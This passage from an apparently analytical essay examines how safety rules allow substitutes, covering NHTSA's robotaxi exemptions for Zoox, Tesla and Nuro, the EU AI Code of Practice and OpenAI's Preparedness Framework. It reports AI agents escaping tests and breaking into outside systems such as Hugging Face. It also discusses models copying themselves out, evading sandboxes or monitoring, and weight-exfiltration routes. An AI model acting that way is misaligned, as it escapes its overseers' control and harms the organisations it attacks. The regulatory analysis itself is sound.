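The explanation for the record also affects which substitutes are acceptable. If MC/DC improves safety by exposing untested code, it has almost no value for the braking network. If it helps mainly because engineers have to study every decision in the program, a demanding review of the training data might provide some of the same benefit. A standard might also work by letting certifiers refuse approval until a developer improves the design, and a new standard could keep that power while changing most of the technical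 requirements. Graydon and Holloway warn that a change in practice that seems harmless could disrupt whatever has been keeping the software safe.

Experiments could answer part of the question. Researchers have studied code inspections by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. They could also plant faults in a neural network and in a conventional program that performs the same task, then compare how well a proposed substitute finds those in the network with how well the method it would replace finds those in the program. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, particularly in a network, where a real fault may be spread across thousands of weights.

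## Robotaxis under vehicle standards that assume a driver

ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States. Carmakers there must follow the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces. These standards cover brakes, lamps, windows, crash protection and much else, but not driving, because states license drivers and until recently every driver was a person. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals lacks equipment that the standards require, and no federal standard includes a test of the software that drives it.

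### Certification without approval

The FAA and the FDA review aircraft and most riskier medical devices before they can be sold, but NHTSA does not approve cars. Under the law set out in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* (2022), manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with every applicable standard, and may not do so if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Zoox (2022), a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, points out in its reply to the order that manufacturers don't have to send NHTSA any evidence. They may use their own tests, simulation or engineering analysis in place of NHTSA's test procedures. NHTSA can inspect the vehicle and demand the evidence after certification.

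A manufacturer that decides a requirement does not apply to its vehicles can act on that decision immediately. If NHTSA disagrees, the vehicles may stay on the road while the agency investigates.

Many of the standards refer to a driver, whom federal rules define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Under Standard 101, the driver must be able to operate certain controls and see certain warning lamps. Standard 111 requires mirrors and a rear-view image, and Standard 135 requires a foot control for the brakes. Standard 104 requires power-driven windshield wipers on "each vehicle", whether or not a human is driving.

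### Wipers and brake pedals without a driver

Windshield wipers let a driver see in the rain. Zoox once wrote on Twitter that its vehicle did not have that issue, but did have sensors that "must be clear of water and debris to function". Windshield wipers would not clear those sensors, but waiving the wiper standard leaves no federal requirement to keep them clear. When NHTSA later exempted Zoox's vehicles, it partly filled this gap by forbidding them to drive in heavy rain, snow or fog.

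A brake pedal transmits the driver's decision to brake, and software can apply the brakes without one. The pedal also lets a person in the car step in when something else goes wrong, for instance if the software has not detected a cyclist. However, putting a pedal back in a robotaxi could make it more dangerous, because a passenger might press it in fast traffic.

The nearest substitute for a driver is a remote assistant. In its exemption letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) required a trained assistant to be on duty, attentive and ready to stop each vehicle. This person depends on a data link, like the remote operator of an uncrewed ship. NHTSA also required Zoox to report every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed the letter allowed, a vehicle covers about 300 metres in that time.

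Other provisions are much easier to replace. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) reports that NHTSA also waived rules on sun visors and on where to place airbag warning labels. Carmakers normally put the label on the visor, but Zoox can put it somewhere else that passengers can still read.

### The legal test for an exemption

A manufacturer that can't certify a vehicle can ask for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code. NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. The manufacturer must also establish one of four grounds:

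- Compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

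Outside hardship cases, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations requires applicants who rely on overall safety to describe any safety features that the standards do not require and to provide the results of any relevant tests, but it does not prescribe a driving test.

Nuro received the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 was a small electric delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. NHTSA waived the requirements for mirrors and a windshield, and part of the rear camera rule. Nuro applied on low-emission grounds, so the main safety question was whether the R2 would be unreasonably less safe without this equipment. Mirrors and a windshield do little for a vehicle that carries no people, so Nuro could meet that test without proving that its software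 drove as well as a person. The exemption lasted two years. Nuro has since turned to licensing its driving software to other companies.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received it, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. Reuters reporter Shepardson notes that NHTSA spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them. A company that could certify its own vehicle would avoid the wait and the cap.

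### Zoox's claim that its vehicle already complied

Zoox certified its robotaxi on 30 June 2022. The vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other, can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox told NHTSA that it had used the agency's test procedures as written for 20 standards and with minor changes for four. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls.

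Where a standard could be read as requiring particular hardware, Zoox looked at the requirement's purpose and origins and at NHTSA's reasons for writing it. Zoox argued that a standard should not dictate a design, because the law defines a safety standard as a minimum level of performance. It also cited NHTSA's 1999 interpretation of a provision of Standard 102 dating from 1968. The provision, read literally, did not allow engines that stop and restart by themselves, but NHTSA told the maker of a hybrid car that it would interpret the provision to allow them because this still served its purpose.

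The precedent supports reading a standard by its purpose, but gives much less support to a manufacturer that does so on its own. NHTSA made the 1999 interpretation itself and intended to amend the standard. In Zoox's case, by contrast, the agency had already held that a vehicle without a brake pedal could not meet Standard 135, and that manufacturers could not certify a vehicle that missed any part of an applicable standard. Zoox disagreed in a public comment in January 2021 and later certified its vehicle anyway.

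The wording of provisions that mention a driver helps Zoox to some extent. Nobody in its vehicle sits behind a steering wheel, so nobody meets the definition of a driver, and arguably the warning lamps do not have to be visible to anyone. But this reading would equally exempt a manufacturer whose software did not respond to a brake failure. It also does not remove the requirement for wipers, which Standard 104 applies to each vehicle.

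Zoox argued that not every part of every standard applies to every design. This is true, but a requirement is safe to ignore only if the hazard it addresses is absent, and a robotaxi can still hit someone behind it or fail to see in the rain. For these hazards, Zoox was in effect claiming that its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) do the same job that mirrors and a clear windshield do for a person. That is plausible, but it needs evidence of how well the sensors and software work. The public cannot judge that evidence, because Zoox's answers on the individual standards are confidential.

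NHTSA opened a formal inquiry in March 2023 and inspected two of Zoox's vehicles. In December 2024 it reported "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Zoox Robotaxis Do Not Meet Federal Safety Standards, Agency Says*. Zoox submitted its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) in June. It still maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It added that NHTSA had already accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls were unnecessary, which could make the remaining requirements ambiguous.

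On 4 August 2025 NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstrations, which falls under a different section of the law, and closed the inquiry. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards. The dispute lasted nearly three years and ended without a court ruling or a concession from Zoox. Another manufacturer could conclude that NHTSA rejects this reading, but also that a company can follow that reading for years and then apply for an exemption.

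### Equivalence for each requirement or for the whole vehicle

The demonstration exemption did not let Zoox keep any fares. In August 2025 the company applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, citing overall safety. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox asked for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted it in July 2026, and it runs until 31 July 2028. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first Part 555 exemption for a driverless passenger vehicle without manual controls.

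The ground of overall safety differs from the ground for new safety features, which compares a feature with the standard it replaces. Suppose human-driven taxis injure 100 people over a certain distance, and two models of robotaxi then cover the same distance in the same conditions. These figures are invented:

| Cause of injury | Human-driven taxis | Robotaxi A | Robotaxi B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing into someone | 10 | 15 | 8 |
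| Poor visibility in rain | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Misjudging traffic | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 135 |

The standards for mirrors and wipers address the first two causes, and no standard addresses the third. Robotaxi A fails a requirement-by-requirement comparison because it injures more people than human-driven taxis when reversing, although it injures far fewer overall. Robotaxi B does better on both hazards that the standards address but injures 35 more people because it misjudges traffic.

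Comparing whole vehicles avoids both mistakes, but it requires data on every important way the vehicle could hurt someone. It also lets a manufacturer offset a new danger to one group by protecting another. Robotaxi A might injure fewer passengers but run over more children behind it. An assessor could guard against this by requiring the vehicle to be safer overall and to meet a minimum level of safety for each serious hazard.

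The law required NHTSA to consider Zoox's overall safety. In an interview reported in Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems clearly exceeded the equivalent performance requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". This suggests that NHTSA based its finding mainly on the equipment and left much of the question of how the vehicle drives to later supervision. If so, its comparison was closer to eight separate comparisons, one for each standard, than to the totals in the table.

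Some of the waived requirements also may not meet the legal test. A brake pedal within a passenger's reach could make a robotaxi less safe. Wipers on a windshield that nobody looks through are useless but nearly harmless, so it is harder to argue that requiring them would prevent Zoox from selling a safe vehicle.

### Evidence about the driving

Robotaxi makers argue that rules protecting a driver's view are pointless when there is no driver. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zoox said its AI driver "doesn't rely on this equipment to view the world". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported Zoox's petition. Critics reply that an exemption removes the rules written for a human driver without testing the software that replaces the driver.

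The makers are right that a computer has no use for a mirror, but this does not show that the computer drives well. Zoox's application described what its driving system could do and how the company would operate it. NHTSA requested more information about both, and parts of Zoox's answers are confidential. However, there was no federal standard for driving performance for Zoox to meet.

Defenders of the exemption can point out that NHTSA would have had even less say over the same software in an ordinary car. As Shepardson notes, a fully self-driving vehicle with the required human controls does not need the agency's approval. Refusing exemptions would therefore keep pedals and mirrors in robotaxis without requiring anyone to test the software. A police officer could at least use the controls to move a stranded car. The critics have identified a gap in the standards that exists with or without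 an exemption.

NHTSA used the conditions of its exemptions to collect evidence on driving after the vehicles began carrying passengers. The 2025 letter had 28 conditions. Zoox could run only 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied further performance figures and met with the agency. The company had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and every month it had to list hard braking, system failures, unplanned help from remote assistants and each time the driving system unexpectedly switched off. It could not replace the software with a less capable version. A month of driving by 50 vehicles can reveal common faults but covers far too few miles to measure the risk of death.

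The 2026 exemption continues this approach. Baker Donelson reports that Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases and be able to order every vehicle to stop if an imminent danger appears. NHTSA can expand the permitted operations as the technology matures, or suspend them. The agency has also said it wants the data to help develop a national standard.

Reporting has already revealed one problem that none of the eight waived standards would have tested for. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox notified the agency five days later, as its exemption required, and developed a software update. Reporting worked in that the regulator learned of the failure and the company responded, but only after the vehicle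 had entered the scene.

A brake pedal also doesn't prevent software faults. In 2024, NHTSA investigated sudden braking by Zoox vehicles after other drivers rear-ended them. The investigation covered 258 vehicles and found reports of four crashes, according to another *ODI Resume* (2025). Zoox had built only 64 vehicles of the type in the certification inquiry, so many of the 258 were presumably its converted Toyota Highlander test vehicles, which have ordinary controls.

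### Tesla's Cybercab and the new standards

Tesla is now making a claim similar to the one Zoox gave up. Its Cybercab has two seats, no mirrors and no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began producing it in April 2026, certified it as compliant and later put a limited number into commercial service in Austin. The day after that service began, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 1,000 vehicles, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. The agency is examining how Tesla concluded that certain standards did not apply.

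Tesla had not applied for an exemption, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would not apply to the Cybercab. He is right if the vehicle complies with federal safety standards. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which it could. Outsiders can't yet compare Tesla's reasoning with Zoox's because the public version of Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 21 questions contains no information, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA has not announced whether it accepts the answers.

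In July 2026 NHTSA issued an interim rule that lets it exempt vehicles built before an exemption takes effect, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains. If Tesla lost the argument, it could therefore seek an exemption for Cybercabs it had already made, though the annual cap would then limit its plans.

New standards could make the argument unnecessary. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed allowing autonomous vehicles without brake pedals and took comments until 27 July, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026). NHTSA is also proposing changes to the mirror rules and plans to revise most of the provisions it waived for Zoox. Until it finishes, existing requirements still apply to vehicles without an exemption.

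Standards for driving itself will probably take longer. Morrison expects NHTSA to develop the first ones before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. To gather data for them, the agency is funding a three-year, $5 million industry consortium, announced in July 2026. If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish about six months after the administration ends. Unless NHTSA holds back the changes to the equipment rules, manufacturers may be able to sell unlimited numbers of robotaxis without pedals or mirrors before there is a federal standard for how they drive.

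## Alternative measures in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

A company can put a highly capable AI model on the European market without the kind of exemption Zoox needed to sell rides in a vehicle that departed from American standards. The EU's AI Act states the company's duties in broad terms and lets it choose how to meet them. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives detailed measures for doing so. It also specifies when a company may replace a measure, or skip some checks because a new model resembles an older one.

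### The Act, the Code and other means

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and calls the companies that supply them providers. Under Article 53, all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

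Neither article specifies how thorough an evaluation must be or how much protection is enough. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details for the most capable models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from providers and civil society. The lead drafters had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement accompanying the full text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

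A provider can prove that it complies with Article 55 in three ways. It can follow a harmonised European standard, if one exists, and be presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. It can also rely on an approved code. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer.

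Article 55 lists no criteria for "adequate", so a provider outside the Code knows its duties but not the standard it must meet. The Code will probably become that standard anyway. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further and told journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation, but only the Code mentions outside evaluators. If the Commission holds to her reading, a provider that rejects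 the Code will still have to arrange outside testing, one of the Code's most demanding measures.

### Replacing a security measure

A stolen model is dangerous because the thief can remove its safeguards. Under the Code, each provider therefore writes a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the provider's systems. It must also cover outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access.

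Appendix 4 lists security measures and the objective of each. Under Measure 6.2, a provider that deviates from a listed measure must adopt alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The provider must justify these alternatives in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office.

One objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, to devices the provider does not manage. The listed measure is to control access on every device that stores them, with an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. Suppose the parameters take up 2 terabytes, and the provider's storage system controls access but can't raise the alert because it can't tell which device receives a file. The provider instead routes all traffic leaving the storage network through a gateway that passes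 at most 1 megabyte per second, and staff check the total every day.

At full speed, a thief would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, and would have to get past the check every day. If the daily total normally varies by about a gigabyte, a slower thief might take a gigabyte a day unnoticed, but would need 2,000 days to take everything, or 500 days if the parameters were compressed to a quarter of their size. By comparison, if the network could carry 10 gigabytes per second, the security team would have only 200 seconds after an alert to stop the copying. The substitute may well protect better than the original measure against theft over the network.

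But the gateway does not stop an employee from plugging a portable drive into the storage system and copying the model. At 1 gigabyte per second, the copy would take 33 minutes. The listed alert should have caught this, so the provider also has to disable the ports or cover this route in some other way. It should then ask testers to try stealing a dummy file of the same size, both through the gateway and with a portable drive. An assessor should ask how the provider moves its own models. Sending one to a new data centre through the gateway would take 23 days, so staff will want a way round it, and a thief could use the same workaround.

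Measure 6.2 is looser than the payment card rules for substitutes. A provider does not have to show that anything prevents it from using the listed measure. The text does not forbid counting a measure that Appendix 4 already requires as a substitute, or having a substitute tested by the person who designed it. The objective still rules out some bad substitutes. For instance, encrypting the stored parameters would not stop an employee who has the key.

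Some objectives are much weaker than others. The objective on copying calls for "prevention", but the one on models copying themselves out calls only for "reduction of the risk", and almost any measure reduces a risk slightly. The assessor can also use the Security Goal to test whether the company could still withstand the ten professionals and the insiders after the substitution.

A model is exempt from all these measures if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. However, a model can be worse overall than a downloadable one and still be better at something dangerous, so the comparison should include dangerous capabilities.

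### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 lets a provider rely on the assessment of an earlier model. The provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for one systemic risk, even if the new model does not qualify for another. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

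If a model qualifies, the provider does not have to engage independent evaluators to test it for that risk, or give such evaluators free access after release. The provider may also be able to skip the public summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the updates the Code otherwise requires every six months for the provider's most capable models. The provider must still assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

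This is reasonable for, for example, a smaller and cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But if the claim of similarity is wrong, the provider has also skipped the outside testing most likely to reveal the error.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models, but a competitor's model will usually be harder to use as a reference. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Accepting every model already on the market resembles the treatment of medical devices sold before 1976. This provision matters less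 over time, because the new model must not be noticeably more capable than its reference, and few companies want to sell a flagship no better than the models of early 2025.

The new model has to meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** After identifying the model's risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur.
- **Benchmarks.** On light-weight benchmarks, which are relatively quick standard tests, the model scores no higher than the reference within a negligible margin of error. The tests must cover both general capabilities and those relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
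- **Known differences.** The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure, but simple statistics show how much this could demand. Suppose each model completes 40% of 400 hacking tasks. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference between the scores has a 95% margin of error of

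1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 0.068,

or nearly 7 percentage points. Equal scores are therefore compatible with a new model that is noticeably better at hacking. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take more than 18,000 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks helps, because they will tend to fail on the same hard ones, but a few hundred quick tasks are still unlikely to make the error negligible. A cautious provider would require the new model to score clearly below the reference.

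The appendix is also unclear about whether a model that skipped outside evaluation has "completed" the full assessment and can serve as the next reference. If it can, minor increases could add up from model to model, as small losses can add up along a chain of predicate medical devices.

A model can lose its status as a safe reference. If a provider learns in March that its reference model helps novices carry out serious cyberattacks, it has until September to find another safe reference for the newer model or complete every check it skipped. Six months is generous, because the Code treats 20 business days as enough to search for outside evaluators and another 20 as enough for most evaluations, or about two months in total.

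The provider's other duties continue during those six months, so a provider that learned of the problem in March could not wait until September to act. It may keep a model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the Code gives an incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update the Model Report.

### Equal outcomes and reading by purpose

Recital (f), one of the statements of principle that precede the chapter's commitments, bears on all of these substitutions. Where providers can "demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, it calls for recognising their methods as advances and considering them for wider adoption, but it does not accept them as compliance. Permission to use alternative methods comes mainly from the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the measures and which the glossary defines broadly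 enough to include methods beyond the state of the art. A provider that relies on such a method must be able to give the AI Office its justification.

The absence of thefts would be weak evidence that a substitute security measure works. If it protected ten models for a year and none were stolen, the rule of three shows that this would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 thefts per model per year. The provider would have to track something that happens more often, such as hired attackers getting past each measure.

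Under recital (i), signatories accept that they must interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Code therefore settles in advance the question on which Hart and Fuller disagreed. A provider cannot defend a dangerous release by pointing to a gap in the wording, and the AI Office would have trouble insisting on a measure that plainly achieved nothing.

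This objective identifies the harm but not how much of it is tolerable. Under the Code, each provider is expected to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. An assessor who interprets an unclear measure by its purpose may therefore apply a standard the provider wrote.

### A model that will run as 300 agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a provider assessed its reference model as a single agent with a code editor. Its new model gets the same scores on light benchmarks, but the provider will sell it as a team of 300 cooperating agents with internet access, a command line and a shared message board. The provider claims the new model is similarly safe with regard to cyber offence.

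Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a company's network. If 300 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^300 ≈ 99.8%.

Their attempts would not be fully independent, because copies of a model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose instead that these agents cannot breach half of all networks, and that each agent has a 4% chance of breaching any of the others. A single agent still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but a team of 300 now succeeds about half the time. Agents that share what they find could do better than either calculation suggests, though the benchmark score would be the same in every case.

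ECO reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models being tested generated more than 700 agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The condition on scenarios should catch the new model, because a team that divides an attack among its members is materially different from one agent helping one hacker. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools and other AI systems, running many copies in parallel, and collusion between models. But the provider writes the scenarios and decides how detailed to make them. If its only scenario is that somebody uses the model to break into a company's network, that scenario fits 300 agents as well as it fits one, and the provider can report that nothing has changed.

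The condition on benchmarks could also catch it. Providers must run these benchmarks under the chapter's general evaluation rules, which require tests to match the model's expected use, including its tools and the software that coordinates it. A provider that followed those rules would test the whole team of agents, but a less careful one might read "light-weight" as permission to test a single agent on short tasks.

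The condition on known differences mentions capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations but omits affordances, the chapter's term for what a model's circumstances allow it to do, such as the tools and computing power it has. A provider would have only a weak argument that the drafters left affordances out deliberately. Many other provisions do list them alongside capabilities and propensities, but the same condition also covers any other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased, and recital (i) calls for doubts to be resolved by purpose. The glossary also treats a model with different tools as a different version and requires comparisons to use a single version, so the provider cannot test the model without tools and then sell it with them.

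The assessor should compare the new model as customers will use it with the reference as the provider originally assessed it. It might seem fairer for the provider to run the reference as 300 agents too and show that the two teams perform equally well. This would show that the models are alike, but not that either team is safe, because the provider accepted the reference as a single agent.

The provider could also release the model as a single agent and add the team of agents later. Measure 7.6 requires a new full assessment before customers get a deliberate change like this, if the change materially alters the model's affordances and undermines the case for its safety. Customers who build their own teams are harder to control. The provider must consider set-ups that people already use with similar models if it knows about them, and after the Hugging Face incident it could not plausibly claim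 to be unaware of teams of agents.

If the claim went unchallenged, no outside evaluator would have to test the model for cyber offence. The AI Office would still receive the provider's justification and could ask for the results of a test with all 300 agents, but someone there would first have to notice that the provider had tested with only one.

### Partial signatories and the first enforcement

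The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has not signed, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by alternative adequate means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Some parts of the other chapters are easier to replace than others. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories' web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to refuse automated copying. A company that trained only on works it had licensed would respect the owners' wishes without checking these files. But it would still have to publish a summary of its training content, because that duty comes from the AI Act itself.

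The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE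 réclame des informations* (2026) notes, so the public cannot tell whether it has asked Meta or xAI to defend their alternatives.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

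The clearest failure to emerge so far is a missing report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that Brussels acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. An assessor can establish that a report is missing much more easily than that an alternative measure is inadequate.

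On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a finding on any substitute security measure, claim of similarity or alternative means of compliance.

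The first question in the planned cases may be whether the Act applies at all, since the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing models on the market. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Andrš also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

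An exemption for research makes most sense if the research stays in the laboratory. Once agents have broken into another company's computers, the main reason for the exemption no longer applies. This argument about the exemption's purpose does not by itself override the Act's text, and a court might still decide that the exemption applies. But signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks during development as well, so OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that the Code does not cover testing.

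### Evasion and obsolescence

Critics of a flexible code worry that providers will interpret it in their own favour. Many of its key words, such as "appropriate", "material" and "negligible", require a judgement that the provider makes first. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results.

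That would take staff, and the AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The experts who led drafting of the chapter had recommended 200 for the full team implementing the Act, half of them in its AI safety unit.

Supporters of flexibility reply that fixed measures would soon be obsolete. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The drafting experts' statement cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, most of them no longer at the frontier. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 could also have become outdated. If it had specified tests of single agents, a provider could have passed every test a year later without examining a team of 700 agents.

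The risk that prescribed methods will become obsolete is a stronger reason for flexibility in evaluations than in security. Encryption of stored parameters and two-factor authentication are likely to remain useful for years, and a provider that wants to drop them should need a good reason. The Code partly reflects this difference. It lists specific security measures and calls for substitutes when a provider departs from them, but it mostly describes evaluations by the quality they must reach.

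Providers would need to improvise less if the chapter were revised regularly. The drafting experts recommended reviewing it on a fixed schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. One sentence of guidance could settle the hard case by adding affordances to the list of known differences. Two years would be a long wait for that sentence, given that the Hugging Face incident came only a year after the Code.

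## OpenAI's cyber safeguards and its own Preparedness Framework

Providers that sign the EU Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but other people drafted the measures around those criteria. OpenAI wrote all of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards it applies to dangerous models, and also judges its own compliance. The current version dates from April 2025, when OpenAI believed its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm through cyberattacks. Within a year and a half, its models had passed both of the policy's cybersecurity thresholds, and each time it was debatable whether OpenAI had complied.

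### What the policy requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

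In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that currently limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, describes the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high.

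The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The first dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from acting against its developers' intentions. It turned on long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause serious harm, without human direction. Four passages matter:

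| Part of the framework | What it contains |
|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, risk column | Attackers could automate and scale up attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks. |
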